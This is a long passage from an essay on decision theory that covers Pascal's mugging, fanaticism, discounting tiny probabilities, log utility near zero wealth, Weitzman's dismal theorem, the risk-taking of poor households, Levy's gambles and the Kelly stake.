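In 2009, the philosopher Nick Bostrom described a case that many people consider a decisive objection to recklessness. An unarmed mugger asks Pascal for his wallet and promises to return the next day with a reward. Pascal doesn't believe him, so the mugger keeps raising the reward until even a tiny chance that he is honest seems to justify handing over the wallet.

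Suppose the wallet is worth 1 unit of utility and Pascal gives the mugger one chance in 10^15 of keeping his word. If utility is unbounded, the mugger can make handing over the wallet the better bet by promising a reward worth more than 10^15 units. If no reward can be worth more than 10^12 units, the expected gain from any promise is at most a thousandth of a unit, so Pascal does better to keep his wallet.

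A bound therefore prevents the mugger from winning just by naming a larger reward. But if Pascal gave this mugger a one-in-a-billion chance of delivering the reward, the expected gain could be as high as 1,000 units and he should still pay. An upper bound also doesn't protect against threats. A mugger who threatens a terrible enough punishment can rob anyone whose utility is unbounded below, including someone with the utility function −1/x.

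Even if Pascal's utility is unbounded, the mugger gains nothing by raising his offer if Pascal's confidence in a promise falls in proportion to its size, as it might with an unreliable bank in the St Petersburg game. But Pascal's utility function does not ensure that he will doubt large promises this much.

### Wilkinson's defense of fanaticism

Wilkinson accepts recklessness, which he calls fanaticism. His main example is a choice between donating $2,000 to one of two charities. One would certainly save a person from malaria. The other does research on computing with positronium, a form of matter that will be common in the distant future. There is a tiny chance that the donation would allow infinitely many blissful lives to exist on such computers. Wilkinson admits that his intuition is against funding the research, even more so when the chance is one in 10^100. But he thinks funding it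 is the better choice, and could be even if the number of lives were finite.

Wilkinson begins with a series of small trades much like the Devil's, then considers what happens when every payoff in a choice grows in the same proportion. He doesn't assume that people should maximize expected value. Under N/(N + 1,000), an even chance of saving five people is better than saving one for certain, but an even chance of saving five million is worse than saving one million for certain. He thinks that choices with the same structure should have the same answer.

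Suppose someone agrees but still rejects fanaticism. Then at some small chance, no number of lives, however large, is better than one life for certain, and by the same reasoning no number is better than a million for certain. At even odds, a large enough number is better. There must be a threshold between these two probabilities, and a tiny change in probability that crosses it matters more than any difference in the number of lives.

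This argument against bounded utility is strong only for people who insist that gambles be ranked the same way at every scale. Many unbounded functions fail that test too, though the root passes. Under ln(1 + N), an even chance of five lives is better than one sure life, but an even chance of five million is worse than a sure million. Anyone who finds it reasonable to become more cautious as the numbers grow, as the logarithm requires here, has already rejected Wilkinson's premise.

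Wilkinson also argues from uncertainty about lives that a choice doesn't affect, and a result of Tarsney's helps explain how. Suppose someone's estimate of the number of happy lives in the rest of history is uncertain by about a billion. Saving one person adds at most about one in a billion to the chance that the total exceeds any given number. A one-in-a-million chance of saving trillions can add far more. If the chances of extreme totals fall off slowly enough, the total is more likely to exceed any given number with the long shot than with the sure thing. By stochastic dominance, the long shot is then better for anyone whose utility rises with the total, whether or not that utility is bounded. Tarsney's rough rule is that this happens when the long shot's probability is greater than the sure benefit divided by the spread of the uncertainty.

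Suppose someone would choose to save one person for certain, however many happy lives history turned out to contain. As long as they are unsure of the number, dominance requires them to choose the long shot, even though they know they would change their mind on learning the number, whatever it was. Wilkinson calls his version of this the Indology Objection. People with bounded utility escape it because their choice depends on the number, but that exposes them to the earlier objection about ancient Egypt.

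Tarsney replies that distant facts can reasonably matter. In his example, a black hole will destroy the Earth, and humanity can build only one of two spaceships. The first will work only if the universe is large and full of other civilizations, and the second only if humanity is alone. The two possibilities are equally likely. Choosing the second ship seems reasonable, because some civilization will then almost certainly survive either way. The example is a good reason to let distant facts affect a choice, but a weaker reason to let them make the rescue of a billion people trivial, which critics of bounded utility find absurd.

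Others question whether Wilkinson's principles support fanaticism. Russell finds that their most general versions count against it, that restricted versions support it, and that every consistent view has strange consequences. In *Egyptology and Fanaticism*, Wilkinson defends the premises against Russell and Goodsell. In *In Defence of Moderation*, Barrett argues that some of the arguments for fanaticism affect only implausible ways of avoiding it, while the rest are just as much a problem for fanatics.

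Fanatics have trouble with dominance, and Beckstead and Thomas show that this does not depend on expected utility theory either. Recklessness implies that, for any good, there is a prize so large that a ½ chance of it is better than that good. Likewise, a ¼ chance of some second prize is better than the first prize, a ⅛ chance of some third prize is better than the second, and so on. A gamble that gives the first prize with probability ½, the second with probability ¼ and so on is better than every prize it can give, so it raises the same problems as Lin's tickets.

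Recklessness also makes infinite goods hard to ignore. If a tiny chance of some vast finite good is better than a sure good, the same chance of an infinite good must be better still. Beckstead and Thomas imagine a distant civilization that has reached the limits of technology and is almost certain that infinite value is impossible. It can use its resources to build a utopia or to keep looking for a way to achieve infinite value. If its members are reckless, they will probably spend nearly everything on the search and continue until they are completely certain it will fail.

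### Ignoring small probabilities

Some people want to keep utility unbounded but avoid recklessness by treating very small probabilities as zero. Nicolas Bernoulli suggested this three centuries ago, and Monton revives it in *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility* (2019) in response to the St Petersburg game and Pascal's mugging. He argues that in some cases, people who maximize expected utility will very likely end up needlessly poor and close to death.

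The simplest rule is to ignore every outcome whose probability is below some threshold, such as one in 100,000. This fails if someone splits an outcome into many less likely ones. Suppose two tickets pay nothing if a coin lands heads. On tails, ticket A pays $1, and ticket B pays $100 plus a tiny bonus that is different for each of a million equally likely numbers. B is never worse than A, and half the time it is at least $99 better. But each of B's winning outcomes has a probability of only one in two million, so someone who follows the rule ignores them all. They value B at nothing and A at 50 cents, so they choose A, which violates dominance.

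One repair is to use the ignored outcomes to break ties. This would help if B were the same as A apart from one improbable bonus, but here the two values don't tie. Another repair is to ignore improbable states of the world instead of improbable outcomes, but states can be split too. A house with a one-in-1,000 chance of burning down this year has only about a one-in-365,000 chance of burning down on any given day, so someone who considers each day separately would ignore the risk of fire altogether. Barrington (2022), in *Deontological decision theory*, argues that this approach cannot avoid depending on how one divides up the possibilities. *Longtermism and Tiny Probabilities* adds that versions of it lead to circular preferences or other violations of dominance.

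Kosonen and others have studied a more promising version called tail discounting. It ranks a gamble's outcomes from worst to best, sets aside a small total probability at each end, and averages the rest. The outcomes set aside only break ties. B's winning outcomes have a combined probability of one half, so nearly all of them now count, and B is better than A. The St Petersburg game also gets a moderate value, about $10 if the threshold is one in 1,024.

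Tail discounting is still timid, and in an especially abrupt way. Beckstead and Thomas point out that if a chance of creating 10^80 happy lives is one trillionth of a percent below the threshold, it is no better than a very slightly higher chance, just above the threshold, of creating one. Tail discounting also permits long shots just above the threshold. If the threshold is one in 100,000, any sure good is still worse than an 11-in-1,000,000 chance of a large enough prize. Nor does tail discounting change the value of small shifts in moderate probabilities. Someone who can reduce the risk of human extinction from 10% to 9.9999999% should pay as much for the reduction as if they had no threshold, because neither probability is small enough to ignore.

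Preferences of this kind can also cost a person money. Suppose someone values each dollar equally and ignores the best 1% and worst 1% of outcomes, measured by probability. They prefer a 1.5% chance of $1 million to a sure $100, because the 0.5% chance they don't ignore is still worth more to them than $100. But if they receive either prize only when a coin lands heads, the chance of $1 million falls to 0.75%, which they ignore entirely, so they prefer the 50% chance of $100.

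1. The person begins with the chance of $1 million if the coin lands heads. They pay $10 to exchange it for $100 if the coin lands heads.
2. If the coin lands heads, they pay another $10 to change back.
3. They now have what they started with and are $20 poorer. If the coin lands tails, they have lost $10 for nothing.

Kosonen considers a money pump of this type a difficult challenge for anyone who ignores small probabilities. Cibinel (2023) argues that every precise version of the approach leads either to cyclic preferences or to choices nearly as fanatical as those it was meant to prevent, and that letting the threshold vary with the situation doesn't help.

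### How far to trust intuitions about small chances

The main evidence against recklessness is that it seems absurd, and Wilkinson gives reasons to doubt this impression. In one study, jurors were as likely to convict on fingerprint evidence with a one-in-100 chance of a false match as on evidence with a one-in-a-million chance. In other studies, many people considered an operation with a 1% risk of permanent harm no worse than one with no risk, and some would pay nothing to insure against a 1% chance of a catastrophic loss. If people treat 1% as zero, it's unsurprising that they also dismiss one chance in 10^100.

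These findings also weaken the case for the Devil's trades. People find each trade attractive because they imagine ten times as much life, but nobody can picture the difference between 10^20,000 years and 10^20,001. Beckstead and Thomas note that intuitions about large numbers of people are also unreliable. They add that people may reject long shots because they can't set aside ordinary suspicions, such as that someone is tricking them. In real life those suspicions are usually correct.

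Tarsney thinks the series of small trades mainly cancels out the intuition against fanaticism, so other arguments have to settle the question. This seems right. We should give more weight to arguments that don't depend on judging a single long shot, such as the conflict between recklessness and dominance, or the raffle in which one life outweighs 900 million more likely ones.

Defenders of bounds would have a much stronger case if they could describe a timid theory that avoids both extreme caution near a ceiling and strange long shots. Beckstead and Thomas say such a theory would be an important achievement, but they know of none. Defenders of unbounded utility would gain most from principles like Wilkinson's that remain consistent when gambles have infinitely many outcomes.

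People who are undecided may not be able to stay neutral. Beckstead and Thomas consider someone who gives some credence to several moral theories and combines them by expected utility. If all of these theories rank one option at least as high as a second, and at least one ranks it higher, the person prefers the first. Under these assumptions, the person's utility function is a weighted sum of the theories' functions. Even if a bounded function has a million times the weight of an unbounded one, the sum is unbounded, so the person must be reckless. One way to avoid this is to act only on the theory that seems most likely.

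## Near zero wealth: the dispute over log utility's lower tail

Nobody will ever offer a prize large enough to test whether log utility has a ceiling, but people sometimes lose nearly everything they own. The function ln x falls without limit as wealth x approaches zero, which can affect how much people with log utility should give up to avoid such a loss. Critics think this lack of a lower bound makes them care far too much about the smallest sums of money.

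### Refusing any chance of ruin

A person with log utility refuses any gamble with a positive chance of leaving them with exactly nothing, whatever the prize. Suppose someone with $100,000 considers a gamble with a 99% chance of winning. The table shows how much wealth they must have after a win for the gamble to be acceptable.

| Wealth after losing (1% chance) | Wealth needed after winning |
|---|---|
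| $1 | $112,332 |
| 1 cent | $117,681 |
| a billionth of a cent | $145,083 |
| nothing | no sum is enough |

A billionth of a cent buys nothing, so a person who loses is equally destitute in the last two rows. Yet a prize of about $45,000 is enough to make the gamble worth taking in one row, while even the wealth of the world is too little in the other.

The logarithm of zero is undefined. If zero wealth is assigned a utility of minus infinity, log utility violates continuity, because no chance of ruin is small enough to accept. A one-in-a-trillion chance of ruin also has the same expected utility as a 99% chance. Someone could rank these gambles by comparing the chances of ruin first and using the logarithm only to break ties, but that person would give up almost all their wealth to cut the chance of ruin from two in a billion to one in a billion.

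Assuming that wealth never reaches zero does not solve the problem. As with −1/x, a mirror image of the St Petersburg game causes trouble even though every outcome leaves the player with something. If the first heads comes on toss n, the player's total wealth becomes e^(−2^n) dollars. That is about 13.5 cents with probability ½, 1.8 cents with probability ¼, 0.03 cents with probability ⅛, and so on. The expected log utility is

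½ × (−2) + ¼ × (−4) + ⅛ × (−8) + … = −1 − 1 − 1 − …

or minus infinity.

This becomes stranger if every outcome is multiplied by 100,000, so that the player ends up with $13,534, $1,832, $33.55, about 1 cent or some smaller sum. Under log utility, they should prefer a billionth of a cent for certain, even though the game has a three-in-four chance of leaving them with at least $1,832. If only the outcomes below one cent were changed, and each was raised to one cent, the game would be worth about $669 to the same player.

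### How much depends on the last cent

Suppose someone with $100,000 faces a one-in-a-million chance of losing almost all of it. The expected loss is about 10 cents. The table shows the most they would pay to avoid the risk.

| Wealth after the loss | √x | ln x | −1/x |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | 18 cents | 46 cents | $9.90 |
| $1 | 20 cents | $1.15 | about $9,090 |
| 1 cent | 20 cents | $1.61 | about $90,900 |
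| a hundredth of a cent | 20 cents | $2.07 | about $99,900 |

Under the utility function −1/x, a person with $100,000 would give up more than nine tenths of it to avoid a one-in-a-million chance of being left with a cent, but only about a tenth if the loss would leave them with a dollar. Logarithmic utility is much less sensitive to how little remains, because each tenfold cut in that amount adds only 23 cents to what the person would pay. The logarithm has no lower bound, but this makes little difference for a risk this small unless the loss leaves exactly nothing.

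The logarithm is harder to defend when poverty is certain. Muraviev and Rogers (2013), in *Utilities bounded below*, ask whether a man who gets one crumb of bread a day is much worse off than a man who gets two. Under log utility of consumption, going from two crumbs to one is as bad as going from $100,000 a year to $50,000. Both men are starving, so it is hard to believe that the second crumb matters as much as half of a comfortable income.

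### Whether ruin is incomparably bad

One reason to treat ruin as special is that it may be impossible to recover from. Peters and Gell-Mann point out that someone who loses a house cannot bet it again. If gains and losses are always proportional to current wealth, a person whose wealth reaches zero stays there, because zero multiplied by any growth factor is still zero.

The logarithm fits this argument well because the loss of log utility is proportional to the time needed to recover. If wealth grows by 7% a year, rebuilding $100,000 takes about 10 years from $50,000, about 238 years from one cent, and forever from zero. But someone with 50 years left to live cannot rebuild $100,000 through growth alone from less than about $3,400, so losses below that level don't affect whether they can recover. People also earn wages, which they can save even if they start with nothing. The argument is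 therefore more convincing for an investment fund than for a person.

Another view is that even death is only finitely bad, because people accept small risks of it for modest gains. Economists call the rate at which people trade money for such risks the value of a statistical life. Weitzman (2009), in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, puts it very roughly at 100 times consumption per person. At that rate, someone who consumes $50,000 a year would accept a one-in-10,000 chance of death for about $500, whereas no sum would be enough if death were infinitely bad.

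This does not directly show how bad poverty is, since being penniless is different from being dead. It implies a floor for the utility of money only if having no money is not infinitely worse than being dead, which most people would probably accept.

The same figure also suggests that the logarithm is a poor way to represent death as extreme poverty. Near a person's present consumption, an extra 1% adds about 0.01 units of log utility, so death must be about 100 units worse than living on. Falling from $50,000 to one cent lowers log utility by only about 15 units. For a loss of 100 units, consumption would have to fall to about 4 × 10^−44 of its present level. Someone who wants to use log utility for money and this value for life should assign death a separate utility.

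A defender of log utility can also argue that nobody's wealth is ever zero, because wealth includes future earnings. *Effect of Labour Income on the Optimal Bankruptcy Problem* (2021) models a person who must make regular debt repayments and can borrow against future wages. The lower limit on this person's financial wealth is the present value of the repayments minus the present value of the most they could earn. If repayments are $12,000 a year, maximum earnings are $50,000 a year and the interest rate is 5%, all continuing indefinitely, the limit is −$38,000/0.05, or −$760,000.

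Counting future earnings as wealth changes the earlier results a great deal. Suppose someone has $100,000 in savings and guaranteed future earnings worth $500,000, and has log utility over the total. They would pay only 11 cents to avoid a one-in-a-million chance of losing all their savings. They would stake all their savings on a coin toss if winning would leave them with more than $220,000 in savings.

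Relatives and governments provide a floor too. In *The desperation threshold*, Du Buisson de Courson (2026) counts social assistance, defaulting on a debt and running away as safety nets, because once someone has reached one of them, losing more money may not lower their utility further. However, these protections can fail together. An illness can end a career, and a war or famine can ruin a person's relatives and government at the same time. The mirrored game also shows that expected log utility can be infinitely negative even if wealth always stays above zero. Preventing this requires either a minimum level of wealth above zero or probabilities that shrink fast enough as wealth approaches zero.

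### Adding to wealth or subtracting from it

The simplest repair is ln(x + k), which has a floor at zero wealth. Statisticians do the same when their data contain zeros. For example, de Courson, Frankenhuis and Nettle (2025), in *Poverty is associated with both risk avoidance and risk taking*, added €1 to all incomes and living costs before taking logarithms.

The choice of k determines how bad ruin is. The table shows how much someone with $100,000 would pay to avoid a chance of losing everything.

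| k | One-in-a-million chance | 10% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 cent | $1.61 | about $80,000 |
| $1 | $1.15 | about $68,400 |
| $1,000 | 47 cents | about $37,300 |

The expected losses are 10 cents and $10,000. If k represents something real, such as a guaranteed pension, a researcher can measure it. Otherwise the theory does not determine k, and a modeler who chooses it is choosing how much people should pay to avoid ruin. The repair also fails if debts can push x down to −k.

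A subsistence level does the opposite. If people need an amount s to survive, economists may use ln(x − s), which falls without limit as wealth x approaches s. Relative risk aversion is then x/(x − s). With a subsistence level of $5,000, it is about 1.05 for someone with $100,000, 2 for someone with $10,000 and 11 for someone with $5,500. This pattern may describe the caution of people who can barely feed their families. But the function moves the point of infinite disutility up to a level that people reach, and it is undefined below that level. Log-log utility has the same drawback at $1.

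### People with nothing left to lose

Falling below a more realistic subsistence level would be very bad, but not infinitely bad. Suppose utility is 1/1,000 − 1/x for anyone whose wealth, x, is more than $1,000, and 0 for everyone else. This function has a floor, but it is no longer concave everywhere, and people near the floor behave quite differently from people with log utility.

- Someone with $900 will take any bet that might leave them with more than $1,000, however bad the odds.
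- Someone with $1,100 will refuse an even bet of $100. But they will stake everything they own on a coin toss that would win them $123, because losing $1,100 is no worse for them than losing $100.
- Someone with more than $2,000 will never stake everything on a coin toss, whatever the prize.

The earlier argument about tangents implies that if utility has a floor and people can borrow without limit, the utility curve must be convex somewhere, and people will accept some unfavorable gambles there.

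Muraviev and Rogers study such people in a model of investment and consumption. An official reviews agents' finances at random times and jails those who are bankrupt, an outcome with a large but finite negative value. They say the problem would become trivial without something like this, presumably because nothing would stop agents from running up endless debts. As an agent's wealth falls below zero, he gradually gives up hope of becoming honest again and plunders as much as he can before he is caught. Very rich agents behave like the investors in standard models, so changing the floor hardly affects them.

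Raising the penalty does not fully prevent this. *Price Variations in a Stock Market With Many Agents* notes that with any finite penalty for bankruptcy, it is easy to construct cases in which people borrow and sometimes default. Log utility avoids the difficulty because an agent who would be infinitely badly off with nothing never risks ending up there. That is convenient for the modeler, but real people do default. Muraviev and Rogers's agents at least resemble real people, though *Utilities bounded below* is a theoretical study and does not test whether bankrupt people behave this way.

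### When expected utility does not exist

The mirrored game's probabilities are contrived, but in *A note on some limitations of CRRA utility* (2001), the econometrician John Geweke showed that common statistical assumptions can cause the same problem. With constant relative risk aversion (CRRA), small changes in the assumed probabilities or in prior information can determine whether expected utility exists.

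Ñíguez, Paya and colleagues (2012), in *On the stability of the constant relative risk aversion (CRRA) utility*, explain why. Economists usually assume that the logarithm of future consumption, y, follows a normal distribution (a bell curve). Expected power utility then depends on the average of e^((1−γ)y), where γ is relative risk aversion, and this average is finite. But consumption data contain more extreme values than a normal distribution predicts. A common alternative is the Student-t distribution, which looks similar in the middle but has fatter tails. Its average of e^((1−γ)y) is infinite, because as y becomes more extreme, its probability shrinks only like a power of y while e^((1−γ)y) grows exponentially.

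When log consumption follows a Student-t distribution, very low consumption drives expected utility to minus infinity if relative risk aversion, γ, is above 1, and very high consumption drives it to plus infinity if γ is below 1. Under log utility, where γ equals 1, expected utility is the mean of log consumption, which is finite for all but the fattest-tailed Student-t distributions.

A simple example shows how much the logarithm can tolerate. Suppose a disaster will divide a person's consumption by e^n for some whole number n, and the chance that n is at least m is 1/m³. Consumption then has one chance in a thousand of falling by a factor of 22,000 or more, and one in a million of falling by a factor of about 10^43 or more. The expected loss of log utility is

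1 + 1/8 + 1/27 + 1/64 + … ≈ 1.20,

which is as bad as a certain fall to 30% of the original level. Under −1/x, expected utility is minus infinity. Log utility fails too if the chance is 1/m instead of 1/m³, and the mirrored game has a tail about that fat.

Bounded utility would avoid the problem, and so would limiting the economy to finitely many possible states. Ñíguez and colleagues prefer to change the probabilities. They multiply the normal curve by a polynomial, which allows for more extreme values but keeps expected power utility finite. They fit the modified curve to 598 months of American consumption data from 1961 to 2011. It fits better than the normal curve but still understates how common extreme values were. Fifty years of data from a stable economy can't show how likely consumption is to fall by a factor of a thousand, so the choice of tail rests mostly on convenience.

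### Weitzman's dismal theorem

The Harvard economist Martin Weitzman built on Geweke's example to study catastrophic climate change. His four-step argument concerns marginal utility, the value of a little extra consumption.

1. Let C be future consumption as a multiple of present consumption. Nobody knows how widely its logarithm could vary, and people must estimate this from a limited number of observations.
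2. Uncertainty about the spread fattens the tails. Even if the logarithm would follow a normal distribution for any known spread, people who have to estimate the spread should predict with something like a Student-t distribution.
3. Marginal utility is 1/C^γ, which grows exponentially as the logarithm of C falls. The probability of such a fall shrinks only like a power of its size, however many observations there are.
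4. Suppose that consumption cannot fall below some level D. As D approaches zero, the expected marginal utility of future consumption grows past every limit.

Weitzman calls this the dismal theorem. Expected marginal utility determines how much present consumption people would give up for one extra guaranteed unit in the future. If expected marginal utility is infinite, the usual cost-benefit analysis no longer works.

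A floor on utility does not prevent this. The theorem applies to any utility function whose relative risk aversion stays above some positive number, including the square root, which is never negative but becomes infinitely steep as wealth approaches zero. It also applies to the logarithm, even though expected log utility can be finite. It does not apply to ln(x + k), because the slope of that function never exceeds 1/k.

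Even if the first extra unit has infinite value, unlimited sacrifice is not justified. Suppose future consumption will equal present consumption, except for a 1% chance of a catastrophe that divides it as in the example above. Expected marginal utility is infinite. But if people can store some consumption safely, nobody can fall below the stored amount, so each further unit has a finite value. With no discounting, the best amount to store is about 1.5% of present consumption under log utility and about 4% under −1/x. This result is much less alarming than the theorem, but it assumes that the stores would survive. If a catastrophe would destroy them, people can only try to prevent the catastrophe.

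In his own policy example, which is about prevention, Weitzman sets D so that consuming D is as bad as death, and derives it from the value of a statistical life. With γ equal to 2 and a value of 100 times consumption, D is about 1% of present consumption. Because the end of civilization might be far worse than one death per person, he also considers a value of 1,000 times consumption, which puts D at about 0.1%. At that higher value, his formula implies that people should give up 83% of their consumption to avoid a 0.5% chance of a catastrophe that ends all life. At the lower value, the figure is 33%. If log utility replaces −1/x and the values of survival stay the same, the figures are 99% and 39%. The result therefore depends much more on the value of survival than on the shape of the utility curve.

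Weitzman argued that bounding utility or cutting off the tail, as he expected critics to suggest, only replaces the infinity with a very large number, which depends on a bound, D, that nobody knows how to choose. Enough observations will make the tail unimportant for any fixed D, but however many observations there are, a low enough D will make it decisive. He thought this problem mattered less for asteroid impacts, because astronomers know roughly how often they happen.

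Nordhaus (2010) argued that the theorem holds only under limited conditions on the uncertainty and on people's aversion to risk. Pindyck (2011) objected that marginal utility should have an upper limit. With such a limit, fat tails no longer imply an infinite willingness to pay, and a thin-tailed distribution can justify more spending than a fat-tailed one. Weitzman (2011) answered that he was far more committed to his basic ideas than to the technicalities. That concession seems reasonable, because the critics are right that the infinity depends on levels of consumption too low for anyone to survive, but removing it does not remove the sensitivity to the value of survival.

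In *Bliss, Catastrophe, and Rational Policy*, Arrow and Priebsch observe that the power-law distributions popular in climate models can make expected utility infinite. They wanted a principled way to avoid this, so they use bounded utility functions, which keep expected utility finite.

Arrow and Priebsch also show that if relative risk aversion is positive at zero, marginal utility must be infinite there, even if utility has a floor. But marginal utility can also be infinite at zero when relative risk aversion is not positive there. Near zero, their function c(1 − ln c) has a marginal utility of −ln c, which is infinite at zero, while its relative risk aversion approaches zero. Its marginal utility grows so slowly that the average is finite under most Student-t distributions, so Weitzman's theorem does not apply to this function either.

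A utility function bounded at both ends guarantees a finite answer, but the answer depends on which function is chosen. Take the bounded function x/(k + x), where x is consumption as a multiple of its present level. To avoid a 0.5% chance of having no consumption, people should give up about 1% of their consumption if k is 1, and about 34% if k is 0.01. Weitzman's complaint about arbitrary bounds also applies here.

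### How poor households take risks

Log utility of total wealth implies that people become more cautious about a gamble of fixed size as they get poorer. A finite floor on utility can imply that the very poorest become bolder. Du Buisson de Courson reviews studies that looked for this pattern. In his model, utility drops steeply where people can no longer meet their basic needs, then flattens at a "rock bottom" below that. This implies that people just above the drop avoid risk and people below it seek risk.

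Several studies of farmers and herders fit this model. In twentieth-century Bangladesh and the nineteenth-century American South, farmers chose between growing food and growing a cash crop, which was riskier but often brought in more. Large farms and the very smallest farms both planted more of their land with the cash crop than medium-sized farms did. In three of four groups of African herders, the poorest households kept mostly sheep and goats, which are more profitable than camels but more likely to die in a drought. Surveys of 11,000 American adults and 206 Indian farmers found that the poorest and the richest were both more willing to take risks than people in the middle.

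Other evidence is mixed. After an Australian flood, homeowners who had lost property took more risks in a gambling task than neighbors whose houses lay just above the water. Studies of other disasters and of conflicts found that risk-taking rose in some places and fell in others. One study found that people in the United States and Japan took more risks just before payday, while another, of low-income Americans, found no difference. *Risk Preferences Under Extreme Poverty* likewise finds no clear pattern in the evidence on whether the poor are more averse to risk. Du Buisson de Courson warns that his review was not systematic and probably favors studies that fit the model.

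De Courson and colleagues tested the model by surveying 472 adults in France and Britain monthly for up to a year. In each survey, participants made seven hypothetical choices between a 50% chance of €800 and a sure sum ranging from €100 to €700.

| Group | Chose more than four gambles | Chose none |
|---|---|---|
| All answers | 6% | 17.4% |
| Lowest 5% by income relative to basic costs | 8.4% | 34.7% |
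| Lowest 5% by their own sense of security | 12% | 23.7% |

Extreme caution was more common among the poorest. Extreme risk-taking was also more common, at 8.4% compared with 6%, but that difference could be due to chance. Anyone who chose more than four gambles preferred a gamble to a sure sum larger than its average payout, which no concave utility function, including log utility, allows at any level of wealth. The predicted V-shape, with risk-taking first falling and then rising as resources shrink, appeared clearly only when the researchers used people's own sense of security and fitted two straight lines. Anxiety might also explain this pattern, if it makes people both feel insecure and answer differently.

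None of this shows the shape of the utility curve near zero wealth. The typical household in the survey had an income of about €3,000 a month, and even the poorest participants in a rich country may have housing, relatives or benefits to rely on. In the model, utility drops at the point where people cannot meet their needs, which may be far above zero. That point varies from person to person, and researchers rarely know it in advance. Du Buisson de Courson acknowledges that the model can therefore fit either more or less risk-taking after a loss, but argues that experiments with a known threshold test it properly. In those experiments, people reliably took more risks when a safe choice would leave them short of the threshold, but they were playing for points or small payments.

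People's financial decisions also depend on more than their utility. Pace and Daidone (2024), in *Impact of development interventions on individual risk preferences*, found that cash transfers combined with a community program made people less averse to risk. But decisions to make risky investments depended mostly on whether people had cash or could borrow. A farmer who avoids a risky crop may be unable to afford the seed. Subjects were also less averse to risk when real money was at stake, which is another reason to be cautious about hypothetical gambles.

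Even perfect answers to such questions could not show whether utility has a floor. For someone whose total wealth is €500, a 50% chance of winning €800 is worth €306.23 under ln x and €306.34 under ln(x + 1). Only the second function has a floor, but a survey that raises the guaranteed sum in steps of €100 cannot distinguish between them.

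## Log utility within realistic limits of wealth

If we cannot tell from ordinary choices whether utility has a floor or a ceiling, perhaps neither matters for money. The smallest unit of cash is a cent, and nobody can own more than the world's total wealth, roughly $10^15. Between those limits, log utility runs only from about −4.6 to 34.5, and root utility and −1/x are bounded too. The functions differ in how much of their range falls at each level of wealth.

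Going from one cent to $10^15 takes 17 tenfold steps, and log utility rises by the same amount with each step. Under square-root utility, 99% of the total rise in utility comes above $100 billion. Under −1/x, where x is wealth, 99% comes between one cent and one dollar. People with square-root utility will therefore take large risks for a chance of enormous wealth, while people with −1/x utility will give up almost anything to avoid being left with only a few cents.

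As with Aumann's trade, limits on wealth make some paradoxes harmless. Levy describes trading $100 million for a one-in-a-million chance of a blank check, where the loser keeps $1. Someone with linear utility would make the trade if they could write the check for a little over $10^14, a tenth of the world's wealth. Someone with root utility would need about $10^20, and someone with log utility about $10^8,000,000. Levy thinks economists are right not to worry about sums like these, so he looks for gambles that lead to absurd choices even with prizes that could exist.

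### Levy's two gambles

The first gamble gives a 1% chance of owning $10^15 and a 99% chance of owning $1. For a power function with relative risk aversion γ, the gamble is exactly as good as a sure wealth of X if

X^(1−γ) = 0.01 × 10^(15(1−γ)) + 0.99.

Unless γ is close to 1, the last term makes little difference, and X is roughly 10^(15 − 2/(1−γ)). X is then about $100 billion if γ is 0.5 and $10 million if γ is 0.75. Levy finds it hard to imagine anyone giving up a sure $10 million for a gamble with a 99% chance of leaving them with a dollar, so he concludes that γ must be above 0.75.

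The second choice is between owning $1 for certain and an even chance of owning one cent or X. The two are equally good if

X^(1−γ) = 2 − 0.01^(1−γ).

Levy expects most people to name an X between $2 and $100. But if γ is 1.15, even the wealth of the world is too little, and if γ is slightly higher, no sum is enough because utility has a ceiling. He concludes that γ must be below 1.15.

| Relative risk aversion | Worth of the first gamble | Prize needed in the second |
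|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | about $100 billion | $3.61 |
| 0.75 | about $10.7 million | $8.04 |
| 0.8 | about $160,000 | $10.55 |
| 0.9 | $14.46 | $23.13 |
| 1 (log) | $1.41 | $100 |
| 1.1 | $1.10 | about $6,600 |
| 1.15 | $1.07 | more than the world's wealth |

Levy adds that the same limits apply to the exponent if utility depends only on wealth above some subsistence level and both gambles start from that level. He thinks the results support Bernoulli's logarithmic utility function.

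### The logarithm and the first gamble

The table also shows a problem with log utility. Under it, ln X is 1% of ln 10^15, so X is 10^0.15, or about $1.41. Someone with log utility would rather own $1.42 for certain than take a 1% chance of owning everything in the world, even though losing the gamble would cost them only 42 cents. Many people would find this as absurd as preferring the gamble to $10 million.

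Levy counts only the high values as paradoxical. If the gamble must also be worth at least $10, γ has to be below about 0.91, and a minimum of $100 lowers that limit to about 0.87. Either requirement rules out log utility. A γ of 0.85 makes the first gamble worth about $890 and requires a prize of about $15 in the second, so it seems to do better than log utility by Levy's method.

These thresholds all rest on introspection. Levy points out that nobody could run the experiment with real payoffs. It is also hard to imagine having a total wealth of $1, with no future wages and nobody to turn to, so a reader who imagines losing the gamble probably pictures an ordinary life with an empty bank account.

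Suppose both gambles concern savings, and the person also has guaranteed future earnings worth $500,000. With log utility over the total, the first gamble is worth about $119,000 in savings, and the second needs a prize of only about $2. Both answers seem sensible, but −1/x now gives sensible answers too, about $5,050 and $2, so Levy's upper limit of 1.15 no longer holds. The lower limit holds up better, since under root utility the first gamble is still worth about $100 billion.

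Levy's argument is therefore stronger against functions close to linear than against more risk-averse ones. He also assumes that relative risk aversion is the same at every level of wealth, and acknowledges that one could drop that assumption instead.

### The Kelly stake

Another argument for the logarithm concerns repeated bets. In 1956 John Kelly, an associate of the information theorist Claude Shannon, worked out how much of their money a gambler should stake on a series of favorable bets. Suppose that each bet wins with probability p, that a win pays as much as the stake, and that the gambler always stakes the same share f of current wealth. Each win multiplies wealth by 1 + f and each loss multiplies it by 1 − f. After S wins and F losses, an initial wealth of W has become

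W × (1 + f)^S × (1 − f)^F.

As *Portfolio Optimization for Binary Options Based on Relative Entropy* explains, the growth rate per bet is the logarithm of the total growth divided by the number of bets. In a long series, the share of wins is almost certain to be close to p, so the growth rate will be close to

p ln(1 + f) + (1 − p) ln(1 − f).

This is also the expected change in log wealth from a single bet. A gambler who maximizes expected log wealth on each bet therefore maximizes the long-run growth rate. The maximum comes where p/(1 + f) = (1 − p)/(1 − f), which gives f = 2p − 1. If the chance of winning is 60%, the best stake by this measure is 20% of current wealth.

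The table shows the results of 100 such bets for gamblers who start with $100.

| Share staked each time | Average final wealth | Median final wealth |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | $724 | $450 |
| 20% | $5,050 | $749 |
| 40% | about $220,000 | $78 |
| 50% | about $1.4 million | $3.34 |
| 100% | about $8.3 billion | nothing |

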